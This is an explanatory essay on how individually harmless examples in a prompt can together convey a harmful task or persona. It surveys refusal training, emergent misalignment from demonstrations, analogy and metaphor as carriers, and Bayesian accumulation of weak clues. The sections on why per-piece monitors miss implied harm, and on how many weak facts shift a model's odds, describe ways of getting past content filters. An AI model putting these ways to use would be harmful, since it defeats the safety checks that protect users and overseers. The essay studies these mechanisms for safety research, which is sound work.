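# Harmful tasks conveyed by harmless examples in a language model's prompt

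## What does it mean for examples to carry a task?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A user supplies some text, called the prompt, and the model writes what comes next. The prompt can be an instruction or a few worked examples. Given examples, the model usually picks up what they have in common and treats the next item the same way. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model gets the task from the prompt alone, and its weights (the numbers set during training) don't change.

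Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but in-context learning complicates this. A prompt may list examples that nobody would object to individually, but that together suggest a task, purpose or character the developers would want the model to refuse.

### Tasks that nobody states

Suppose a prompt gives three pairs, Japan and Tokyo, Chile and Santiago, and France and Paris, followed by Egypt alone. A capable model continues with Cairo, even though the word "capital" never appears in the prompt. Each pair is a demonstration, an input together with its answer, and Egypt is the query, the input that the model has to answer. The example comes from *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025), which compares it with a written instruction to map a country to its capital city. The two prompts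 call for the same answer, although they share only the query.

In-context learning became a subject of its own when Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They typically gave the model between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as its prompt could hold. Fine-tuning, which unlike in-context learning changes the model's weights, typically took thousands of examples per task or more. Brown, Mann and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one it met in training. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, call these skill learning and skill recognition. For harmful tasks the difference is probably smaller than it looks, because a model that can only recognise tasks can still draw on all those in its training text.

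If the countries stay the same but the answers become currencies (Japan and yen, Chile and peso, France and euro), the right answer for Egypt becomes the pound. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses capital and currency as two related tasks on the same input. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) has more such pairs, such as giving the first or last item of a list of letters, and giving the past tense or "-ing" form of a verb. When the demonstrations paired each list with its last item, the model gave the last item for a new list 95% of the time, although giving the first item is an equally sensible thing to do with a list.

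A single demonstration often fits several tasks. One of the cases in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) is the pair "let" and "let", which could illustrate the past tense or plain copying; "make" and "made" could not. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) has a more practical case. An employee gives a model two examples of creating cloud storage for named users, and then a new name. Sometimes the model kept the server region from the examples, and sometimes it chose a region to suit the apparent national origin of the name. One more example, with a name of that same origin, made it clear that names should not matter, and the model then got other names of that origin almost entirely right. The extra example was as dull as the others. What it changed was the latent task, the unstated task that would best explain all the demonstrations together. (A formal theory of in-context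 learning treats each demonstration as evidence for one latent task over another.)

Content is what a piece of text is about, judged on its own. Task structure is the rule, relation or role that the demonstrations in a prompt share, whatever their content. Either can change without the other. Replacing Japan and Tokyo with Kenya and Nairobi changes the content but keeps the structure. Davidson and colleagues build a control prompt that keeps every word but removes the task by shuffling the answers among the inputs, so that France might go with Tokyo and Japan with Paris.

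### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers add refusal to a model fairly late in its training. The best-documented case is probably Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the data and intermediate versions along with the finished product. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the models are first pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). They are then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and on a further 50 or 100 billion to get them used to long documents. The result is a base model, which does little except complete text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model doesn't follow instructions and indiscriminately reproduces the patterns of its training text, including toxic ones.

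Three further stages turn the base model into an assistant:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate answers chosen as good examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 procedure, puts this stage at 2.1 million examples.
- Preference optimisation shows the model two answers to the same prompt and adjusts it to favour the better one. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the Olmo 3 recipe has about 150,000 pairs.
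- In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. For mathematics and code a program can check the answer. For matters of taste and manners, many developers first train a second model to predict which answers people prefer.

Developers build safety training into these stages through their choice of data. In SFT, they mix in harmful prompts with refusals as the example answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples, which was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. For preference optimisation, the recipe in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) samples several answers to each harmful prompt. When these include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the two form a pair with the refusal as the preferred answer.

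In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on the smaller Olmo 3 model. On a benchmark of harmful requests, 39.0% of the base model's answers were unsafe, compared with 3.0% after SFT. Preference optimisation then raised the rate, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 3.9%. On a second benchmark, the finished model was about twice as unsafe as the SFT version (9.8% against 4.8%). Training can thus give a model a strong tendency to refuse, but later training for other purposes can partly undo it.

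The same stages also give the model a persona, meaning the character whose views and manner its answers express. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) find in *The Assistant Axis* that models can represent many personas and that the helpful Assistant is only the default, which post-training cultivates.

In the two recipes above, the model learns to refuse prompts that are harmful on their own. It could draw at least two lessons from such data: to refuse harmful purposes, however they are conveyed, or to refuse the kind of text that harmful requests tend to contain. Both fit the training pairs about equally well. Refusal training is therefore itself a set of examples that is ambiguous between tasks, and it may have included few examples that would determine which one the model learned.

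### Where the harm can lie

The two lessons come apart only for some prompts, and which ones depends on where the harm is.

- Stated harm is in the query. A user asks outright for help with something dangerous. There may be demonstrations too, and they may be entirely ordinary, but the final request gives the purpose away.
- Shown harm is in the demonstrations. They might show an assistant recommending reckless investments, after which the user asks an innocent question about something else.
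- Implied harm is in neither. The query and every demonstration would pass inspection alone, and the only harmful thing is the latent task, or the persona, that best explains them together.

Harm shown in a prompt's examples can spread to a model's answers on other topics. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) gave models 16 demonstrations of bad advice on medicine, money or extreme sports, then asked harmless questions from other areas. They counted an answer as misaligned if it expressed harmful aims, views or advice that developers train models to avoid. Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 21% of the time, and two of the Qwen models never did.

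Their second experiment falls somewhere between shown and implied harm. The demonstrations were common misconceptions, such as the belief that knowing a person's true name lets you curse them. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 24%, even though a filter for harm would flag none of these demonstrations. They were all false, however, and in the pure case of implied harm the demonstrations are true as well as harmless.

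### Why judging each piece alone is not enough

Many systems add a monitor, a separate classifier that reads the model's prompts or answers and flags harm. The simplest design judges each piece of text by itself and blocks the prompt if any piece fails. It can catch stated harm, because the query fails, and shown harm, because a demonstration fails. It may miss either in practice, but in both cases at least one piece contains evidence of the harm.

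Implied harm poses a problem in principle for a monitor that checks each piece of a prompt separately. Suppose every piece of a harmful prompt also occurs in some innocent prompt, as ordinary facts and questions do. If the monitor passes all innocent prompts, it must pass each of these pieces, and therefore the harmful combination too, however accurately it judges single pieces. It can catch the combination only by also blocking some innocent prompts. This is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Adding up suspicion scores across the pieces helps only to the extent that each piece carries a faint trace of harm, such as a topic slightly more common in harmful prompts.

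Some evidence suggests that this gap exists in real filters. Kim, Berczi and Ududec used harmless biographical facts to lead models into a harmful persona, and report that content filters flagged 3% of such inputs, compared with 24–33% for a direct instruction to the same effect. The filters also missed the direct instruction most of the time, so they were not strong.

Analogy belongs under implied harm, though it looks different from a list of demonstrations. An analogy maps a source, which the text describes, onto a target, which the text may or may not name. In the capitals prompt, for example, the model has to find the city that is to Egypt as Paris is to France. In longer analogies, the source can fill the whole text and the target can go unnamed. The text of George Orwell's *Animal Farm* is about pigs and horses, and readers infer the connection to the Soviet Union. A censor searching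 it for a list of Soviet names would find none. A harmful analogy would work the same way, with a harmless source in the text and a harmful target left for the reader to infer. Such analogies can be harder to monitor than demonstrations, because the model may answer entirely in terms of the source. Its output then looks harmless too, so a monitor on the output would work no better than one on the input.

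An analogy does harm only if useful detail carries over from its source to its target, and often it doesn't. A dark fable about a fox and a henhouse, for example, doesn't teach anyone how to commit burglary.

### Demonstrations that nobody chose

This matters even when nobody is trying to trick a model. Software now assembles most of a model's prompt, and plenty of what it includes can work as a demonstration, whether or not anyone meant it to.

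Retrieved documents are the mildest case. Many systems search a collection for relevant passages and paste them into the prompt, and Afonin and colleagues warn that these can bring in misaligned patterns even without an attacker. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested when this happens by giving a Gemini model the same harmful answers either as demonstrations or as document excerpts to consult. The rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions stayed below 1% with documents and was 30 to 32 percentage points higher with demonstrations. In a separate retrieval test, on questions close to the documents' own topic, unsafe answers were rare when the prompt presented the passages as evidence (1.0% for finance, 2.6% for sports), but rose to 18.8% and 54.5% when it presented them as behaviour to continue. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no gap between demonstrations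 and documents. So for some models, whether a retrieved document acts as a demonstration depends on whether the surrounding prompt treats it as a pattern to continue.

Agent memories are a closer match for this problem. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, and some agents store records of past tasks and retrieve similar ones before starting a new one. According to *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), a faulty record retrieved as a demonstration can spoil the current run, and if the agent stores that run, the fault can affect later tasks too. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) adds a further step, in which the agent distils the spoiled run into a general lesson and the error becomes part of its stored knowledge. These studies look at mistakes rather than harms, but the mechanism doesn't seem to depend on that difference. A series of individually reasonable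 shortcuts could add up to a bad policy in the same way.

Long conversations also contain examples, since each earlier exchange pairs an input with the model's own answer. Radmard reports in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* that models can infer a past persona from yes-or-no answers to nonsensical questions, and that they act on it when safety-related questions follow, even though the two sets of questions are unrelated in meaning. But a longer conversation doesn't always strengthen a persona. In *Persistent Personas?* (2026), models with an assigned persona drifted back towards their ordinary behaviour as the dialogue went on.

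The argument about monitors applies only to a monitor that examines each piece of the prompt separately. The model has to combine the demonstrations, whether to answer "Cairo" or to continue a harmful pattern, so the information needed to refuse is already somewhere in the network. It is uncertain whether safety training has connected refusal to the inferred task or only to the content of the words in the prompt.

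## What does a model take from its examples?

Safety training can tie refusal to an inferred task only if the model infers one. Examples can teach a model several things, not all of which amount to a task. A prompt might contain 16 film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a new review. The model could learn that the inputs are film reviews, that the answer is always one of two words, or that the answer comes on the line below the review. It could also learn the rule that connects a review to its answer. Because judging sentiment is such a familiar task, the reviews and the two words may be enough for the model to identify it, even if the answers are incorrect.

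Harmless examples could hardly convey a harmful purpose to a model that learned only their layout and vocabulary. Their harmlessness offers much less protection if the model also learns the rule they follow and can apply it to a new subject.

### Taking the demonstrations apart

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the answers in a prompt's examples need to be right. They used six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, and 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Most prompts had 16 examples. When the researchers replaced each correct answer with a random permitted answer, scores fell by only 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice, and the models usually still did better than with no examples.

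Other ingredients turned out to matter more:

- When random sentences from an unrelated source took the place of the real inputs, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups.
- When random English words took the place of the real answers, scores fell by 5 to 16 points. This held for models that predict the answer from the input. It mostly disappeared in a reversed set-up, where the model rates how likely the input is given each answer.
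- When the prompt listed only inputs or only answers, so that the format of pairs was gone, the demonstrations were about as useless as having none, or worse.

One model, which had extra training in in-context learning, kept 95% of the benefit of demonstrations on classification even when they paired random sentences with random labels. Min and colleagues concluded that pretraining had already taught the models to connect a glowing review with the word "positive", and that the demonstrations mostly helped them use that ability. In-context learning might therefore fail, they added, on tasks the model hadn't already learned.

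But an average over many datasets can hide large differences between them. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Yoo et al., 2022) looked at 17 datasets one by one and fitted a straight line to each, y = a + bs, where s is the percentage of demonstrations with correct answers and y is the model's accuracy. The slope b is the accuracy lost for each point of correctness lost. It averaged 0.309 in the main set-up, but ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The highest value came from a hate speech dataset, on which the model GPT-J did about 80 points worse with entirely wrong answers than with correct ones. Where the slope was below 0.1, the models could barely do the task in the first place, so some of their apparent insensitivity to correct answers was probably due to having little accuracy to lose.

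Random answers in the examples also have a different effect from wrong ones. In a task with two possible answers, random answers are right about half the time and give the model no rule to learn. If every answer is wrong, the examples consistently follow the reverse of the usual rule, and a model that learns this reversed rule will score very low. A large drop in accuracy can therefore mean that the model learned a great deal from its examples.

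### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, set out to measure task recognition and task learning separately, since earlier experiments had mixed the two. They define task recognition as using only the inputs and the set of answers, regardless of which answer is paired with which input, and task learning as depending on that pairing.

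When the answers in the examples are random, a model can only recognize the task. To isolate learning, Pan and colleagues removed all wording that described the task and replaced the answers with arbitrary symbols, usually numbers. They drew a new assignment for every prompt, so 0 might stand for "negative" in one and "positive" in the next. They tested random answers, arbitrary symbols and ordinary demonstrations on 16 datasets and three families of models (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT).

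Recognition barely improved with larger models or more examples. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, already beat guessing by around 10 points after eight examples with random answers. Learning improved with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary numbers as labels as they did with the real ones. Learning improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

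The boundary between recognizing a task and learning one is unclear. A model that sees 0 and 1 after film reviews might work out that 1 means "positive" and then use what it already knows about sentiment. Pan and colleagues concede that this could count as an advanced form of recognition. For harmful tasks, this in-between case is probably the most worrying, since only the surface of the examples would be new to the model.

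Variety in pretraining seems to help a model learn new tasks from its examples, as well as recognize tasks it already knows. Mao and colleagues describe an experiment on models pretrained only on linear functions. After pretraining on a small set of functions, a model behaved as if it were choosing among those it had seen. After pretraining on a larger set, it fitted new functions by least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data. In ordinary language models, the two abilities seem to compete. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both through pretraining in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* and found that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

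Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested whether models follow examples that contradict their prior knowledge. They swapped the labels in the demonstrations, so that good reviews were labeled negative and bad ones positive, but scored the model's answers by the true labels. A model that relied on its prior knowledge would still do well, while one that learned the swapped rule would score far below 50%. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. OpenAI's later model text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% accuracy, so it mostly followed the examples over its prior knowledge.

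The same researchers tried meaningless labels, "foo" and "bar". Large models lost little accuracy, but small models lost a lot. On one dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM did no better than chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters, but well above chance at 540 billion.

After being trained to follow instructions, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM did 9.6 points better with meaningless labels than the untuned version. But models tuned this way stopped following swapped labels. Even when every demonstration had the wrong label, they never did worse than guessing, whereas an untuned PaLM's accuracy fell to 31%.

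This suggests that later training makes it harder for examples to override what a model knows. If that includes refusing, examples shouldn't override it either. But harmless demonstrations of a harmful task don't contradict anything the model knows, so they are more like the "foo" and "bar" case, where tuning made models follow the examples more closely. None of these experiments involved harmful tasks, though, and training a model to refuse may well work differently from training it to follow instructions.

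### The same tests on newer models

Later work weakened the link between model size and following the examples. Kossen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that the predictions of LLaMA and Falcon models almost always depended on the labels shown, although preferences from pretraining persisted. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models that saw swapped sentiment labels agreed with them 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another. Both figures are about chance, so the examples disrupted the old rule without teaching the new one. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model did follow swapped labels on closed-domain tasks when it reasoned step by step.

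Examples can also lead some recent models to override knowledge much firmer than the meaning of a label. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) covers Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, two families of models that read images as well as text. The test images contradicted ordinary knowledge, for example in the colour or number of things they showed. Without examples, the models often gave the true count a probability near zero. With 16 examples, that probability rose steeply, while answers on ordinary images barely changed. Those answers should have got worse if the models had only learned to give odd answers. The models seem to have learned something more general, such as going by the picture when it conflicts with memory.

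Other models take much less from their examples. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) applied the shuffling test to two models that process audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. When the researchers shuffled the answers among the audio clips, the models followed the demonstrated format as well as before. Transcription got worse, since it has no fixed list of possible answers. Overall, the results suggested that these models mostly took the format and the set of answers from their examples, not the mapping from clips to answers.

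A model can even stick to the set of answers in its examples instead of following an obvious rule. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave small models short descriptions of animals to label as "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", six models labeled at most 12% of the dogs correctly, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. In another version, the labels were nonsense words from a list of five, including "foo" and "vex". Four models put 42–67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

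Liu takes this as evidence that models retrieve answers from the vocabulary on display instead of inferring a task. I don't think the experiment can establish that. Eight examples with the answer "cat" are also strong evidence that the task is "always say cat", and a prompt with only nonsense answers provides little evidence that the next answer should be in English. How far a model weighs its examples as evidence is a separate question. The main tests also used models of at most 8 billion parameters without instruction training. In one tuned model, the usual chat format reduced the gap to 18 points.

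This leaves open whether a model that follows a rule can also state it. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested this with artificial items that had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high. A hidden rule used at most four of the attributes, for example by requiring that one be high and another be low or medium. Four open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, saw 100 or 200 labelled items, which was enough to single out the rule. They then labelled new items correctly 67–83% of the time. The rules they stated when asked gave the correct label for the same items only 50–63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

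The models never named exactly the right attributes, and usually they listed nearly all of them. They did much better when the researchers supplied the true rule, so applying a rule was not the main obstacle. After training on both stating rules and predicting labels, a 7-billion-parameter model recovered the rule 97% of the time, up from zero, and did almost as well on types of rule it hadn't trained on.

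The gap may mean that the models inferred a rule they couldn't put into words, or that they had no rule and labelled each new item by its resemblance to earlier ones, which could easily get them to 70 or 80% accuracy. Either way, asking a model what its examples have in common looks like a poor check on what it will do with them, at least without training for that purpose.

### Structure-mapping

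In most of these tests, the query resembles the demonstrations; for example, both are film reviews. The source and target of a harmful analogy, however, can be about entirely different things. The standard account of how people connect the two comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983).

Gentner distinguishes attributes from relations. An attribute describes one thing (the sun is yellow), while a relation links two or more things (the sun attracts a planet). Higher-order relations link other relations (one event causes another). In an analogy, people pair the objects of the source with the objects of the target, carry over some of the relations among the source objects, and drop the attributes. They favour relations that belong to a connected system, especially a causal one, over relations that stand alone, a preference Gentner calls systematicity.

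Suppose someone understands water tanks and wants to understand heat. The source is two tanks with a pipe between them, one fuller than the other. The target is a hot stone in a bucket of cold water. The mapping goes like this:

1. Pair the objects. The fuller tank corresponds to the stone, the emptier tank to the water in the bucket, and the water that flows through the pipe to heat. The level in a tank corresponds to temperature.
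2. Drop the attributes. The tanks may be tall, steel and painted green, but none of this applies to the stone.
3. Carry over the simple relations. One level is higher than the other, so one temperature is higher than the other. Water flows from the first tank to the second, so heat flows from the stone to the bucket.
4. Carry over the relation that connects these. The difference in levels causes the water to flow, so the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow.
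5. Draw a new conclusion. Water stops flowing when the levels match, so heat should stop flowing when the temperatures match.

Analogy is useful because of this last step. Someone who knew only about tanks now has a true belief about heat that nobody told them. Systematicity explains why they reached this belief and not a silly one, such as that heat is wet. They transferred the whole causal chain, and the wetness of water isn't part of that chain.

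In Gentner's account, the two sides of an analogy share relations but few attributes, while in literal similarity they share both. A prompt that goes from Japan and Tokyo to Egypt is close to literal similarity, because Japan and Egypt are both countries. A comparison between tanks and hot stones is closer to analogy, because they have hardly any attributes in common. Attributes largely belong to a prompt's content, and relations are the core of its task structure.

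### Do language models map structure?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 and university students the same puzzles. In one kind, a string such as "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way, which gives "i j k m". Harder versions add a step, such as applying the change to a string with doubled letters. Another kind used grids of digits with one cell missing, where the digits follow rules along the rows and columns, much like the shapes in Raven's matrices, a well-known intelligence test. GPT-3 matched or beat the students in most of these settings. It did worse than people at matching stories by their causal structure, which is the closest of the tasks to what Gentner had in mind.

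Lewis and Mitchell (2024) objected that GPT-3 might have succeeded because it had seen so much text that uses the ordinary alphabet. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they shuffled some of the letters and showed the new order in the prompt. If "d" and "m" trade places, the letter after "c" is "m", so a string that ends in "c" should now change to end in "m". They also tried alphabets made of symbols. The rule is the same in every version, so someone who had grasped it should still be able to apply it. People mostly could, but GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did noticeably worse than with the ordinary alphabet. In later work, Lewis and Mitchell also moved the empty cell in the digit grids, with a similar result.

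Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the shuffled alphabets test something besides analogy. To find the next letter in an unfamiliar order, the solver has to locate a position in a list and count from it, and language models of that time were bad at counting. Webb and his colleagues found that GPT-4 did about as well as people on the altered problems when it could write and run code to do the counting.

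The reply seems right about why the models failed, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A model that needs a program to apply a simple relation to an unfamiliar alphabet has a less flexible grasp of that relation than a person does. But people also need working memory and attention to solve these puzzles, and we wouldn't conclude that a distracted person who fails one lacks the concept of "next".

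Earlier work in this debate used analogies between letters. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) instead used problems that require transferring relations between the meanings of words to another domain. Advanced models matched people on many versions of the problems, but models and people responded differently to some distracting details.

Harder tests give weaker evidence that models can learn from their prompts. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models had to learn an unfamiliar structure from the prompt and use it in a new problem. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did not fully solve this, though many of the leading models did markedly better than the open ones, especially when the structure was a simple line. *CL-bench* (2026) requires models to learn new rule systems, procedures or laws from long documents.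 Ten leading models solved 17.2% of its tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores are best treated as a lower bound on current ability.

I think the dispute over alphabets matters less for harmful tasks than it appears to. Lewis and Mitchell showed that models struggled with familiar relations in unfamiliar settings. A harmful analogy would usually use a familiar relation and lead to a familiar subject, and models did well on such problems even in their experiments.

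### Metaphors in training data

A metaphor is a small analogy that has become part of ordinary language. When someone "attacks" an argument or a patient "battles" an illness, a word from one subject describes something in another. If analogies can carry a pattern between subjects, the many metaphors in training text might help harmful patterns spread.

Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*. They built on the finding that a model fine-tuned on harmful advice in one subject often gives misaligned answers in others. Their main model was Qwen3-32B, and the harmful advice was medical. The test questions covered computer security, law and common misconceptions (the TruthfulQA benchmark). A second copy of Qwen3-32B graded the answers for harm on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted the top two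 grades as misaligned.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained one version of the model on 42,700 poems before the medical fine-tuning and left the poems out for another version. In the second, they used a language model to find metaphors in the harmful medical advice and masked all of them before fine-tuning. For comparison, they masked the same number of random tokens in another copy of the advice. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

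| Test questions | Without poems | With poems | Random tokens masked | Metaphors masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 24.5 | 53.8 | 47.1 | 28.8 |
| Law | 23.8 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 19.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 13.5 | 45.0 | 18.3 | 15.7 |

(The masking experiment trained the model for twice as long, so the two halves of the table aren't comparable with each other.)

The poems have a large effect, but it's hard to say how much of it comes from metaphor. The comparison model had no further pretraining, and further pretraining on any text might have weakened the model's earlier safety training. A comparison model pretrained further on the same amount of plain prose would have helped to settle this. Hu and colleagues ran a partial check on a smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, by masking the metaphors in the poems. This model's harmful advice was about law. Its rate of misaligned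 answers on security questions was 7.0% without poems, 12.9% with masked poems and 16.4% with full poems. On medical questions, the rates were 24.4%, 28.5% and 33.8%. So 63% of the increase on security questions and 44% of the increase on medical questions remained when the metaphors were masked.

The masking experiment is the better of the two, because both versions of the advice lost the same amount of text. Its weak point is the metaphor detector. On a standard test set, only 49% of what it marked was metaphorical, and it found only 45% of the metaphors. Hu and colleagues point out that the missed metaphors probably make the measured effect smaller than the true one. The false alarms are a bigger problem, because random masking often removes words like "the" and "of", while a metaphor detector tends to pick vivid verbs and nouns, whether or not they are metaphors. Part of the drop could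 therefore come from losing the most meaningful words in the advice. The effect was also much smaller in the DeepSeek model, at 1.8 to 4.8 points.

In another test, the researchers put examples of good medical advice in a misaligned model's prompt rather than its training data, and changed the metaphors in some of them. When they replaced a metaphor of safety with one of danger, the rate of the most harmful answers rose from 20% to 40%. When they replaced a vague metaphor with a concrete one (comparing pain to a car's warning light), the rate fell from 40% to 20%. These results are suggestive at best, because the two starting rates already differed by 20 percentage points, as much as the rate changed in each case.

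The study gives moderate support to the claim that figurative language helps harmful training spread from one subject to another, but much less to the stronger claim that models map a harmful structure between subjects in Gentner's sense. The word "bypass", one of the study's own examples, appears in both medical advice and discussions of security controls. A model could connect those subjects because they share a word, without carrying over any system of relations. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by keeping the figurative words but breaking the correspondence between the two subjects, as shuffling the answers does for ordinary demonstrations.

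## Does a model weigh examples as evidence about the task?

According to the best-known theory of in-context learning, models use the examples in their prompt roughly as evidence for one task over another. For example, eight "cat" labels in a row are evidence for the task "always say cat". If the theory is right, harmless examples can together convey a harmful task even when each is only weak evidence for it, and we can estimate how many examples that takes.

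### Averaging over possible tasks

The theory comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They suppose that pretraining leaves a model with a stock of possible tasks, which they call latent concepts. Before reading a prompt, the model has some degree of belief in each task, called the prior. Each task predicts the demonstrations more or less well, and the likelihood measures how well. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior, the belief in each task after the demonstrations. The model then answers the query by averaging over the tasks:

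p(answer | prompt) = sum over all tasks of p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The last factor is the posterior, the probability the model assigns to each task after seeing the examples. The demonstration "let" and "let" fits both the past tense and plain copying. If the model assigns 70% to the past tense and 30% to copying, it should answer the query "make" with "made" with probability 0.7 and "make" with probability 0.3. Adding "put" and "put" would not change the posterior, since both tasks predict it equally well, but adding "sing" and "sang" would almost rule out copying.

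Nobody trains a model specifically to infer a task from examples. Xie and colleagues trace the ability to the coherence of ordinary documents. A short biography usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model can predict the next words better once it recognizes the text as a biography. Pretraining therefore favors models that can identify the kind of document from its first few sentences. The same skill is needed for a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then names Marie Curie. GPT-3 continues this prompt with "Polish".

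Prompts made of demonstrations differ from ordinary documents, though. In a real biography, "German" might come before "physicist" but hardly ever before "Mahatma Gandhi", so the model has rarely seen transitions like those between demonstrations. Xie and colleagues prove that the model can still infer the task. Each demonstration provides some signal, which is the amount by which the true task predicts it better than a rival task does, while each transition adds a limited amount of error. If the signal exceeds the error for every rival, the probability the model assigns to the rivals shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate, and its answers become as accurate as possible.

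Longer examples give a model more evidence about the task, and some of that evidence is in the inputs. This may be why performance fell so little when Min and colleagues gave models examples with random answers.

The proof assumes a model that has learned its pretraining text perfectly. *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, makes the same assumption in a related result and shows that such a model would perform Bayesian averaging over tasks. Experiments are needed to show how close real models come to this.

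### An artificial world with five tasks

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on a small dataset they built, called GINC. They generated its 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in total, from five hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and produces a symbol at each one. Each of the five represented one latent task, and each document came from only one of them. They trained small networks from scratch on these documents, then prompted them with up to 64 demonstrations of 3 to 10 tokens each.

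Accuracy improved with both the number and the length of the demonstrations. In one set-up, with 64 of the longest demonstrations, a 12-layer transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) got 81% of the answers right and a 16-layer one got 85%, although both predicted ordinary documents equally well. An LSTM, an older type of network, got 96%, so the effect doesn't depend on the transformer's design.

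Three changes to the experiment made in-context learning fail:

- When all the pretraining documents came from one process, the model never had to work out which process it was reading, and demonstrations didn't help it later.
- When the documents consisted of random transitions, the model saw every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but no consistent process behind them.
- When the demonstrations came from five new processes, the model couldn't pick them up.

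The first two failures support the claim that in-context learning comes from having to identify a hidden task. The third is only weak evidence that a model can't infer a harmful task that its developers have kept out of the pretraining text, because five tasks are very few. A real model's training text contains many tasks, and a new harmful task may just recombine parts of them. Xie and colleagues suggest that models might reach some unseen concepts this way.

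### How weak clues add up

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The posterior odds of a hypothesis are its prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a text is about a certain harmful character. It then reads a series of harmless facts. Each fact is twice as likely to appear if the text is about that character, so each one doubles the odds.

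| Facts read | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 to 500 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1 to 31 | 3% |
| 8 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 10 | about even | 51% |
| 12 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 15 | 33 to 1 | 97% |

All the facts are equally strong evidence, but the first five barely change the probability, while the ninth through twelfth raise it from 20% to 80%. A developer who tested a model with five such facts would probably conclude that the facts were safe.

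The calculation assumes that the facts are independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, one fact gives no further information about another. Real facts often overlap. For example, someone who lives by the sea is more likely to own a boat and to eat a lot of fish. If the 15 facts fall into five groups of three, and the facts in each group all give the same information, they count as only five independent facts. The probability of the harmful character is then 3%, but a model that ignored the overlap would calculate 97%.

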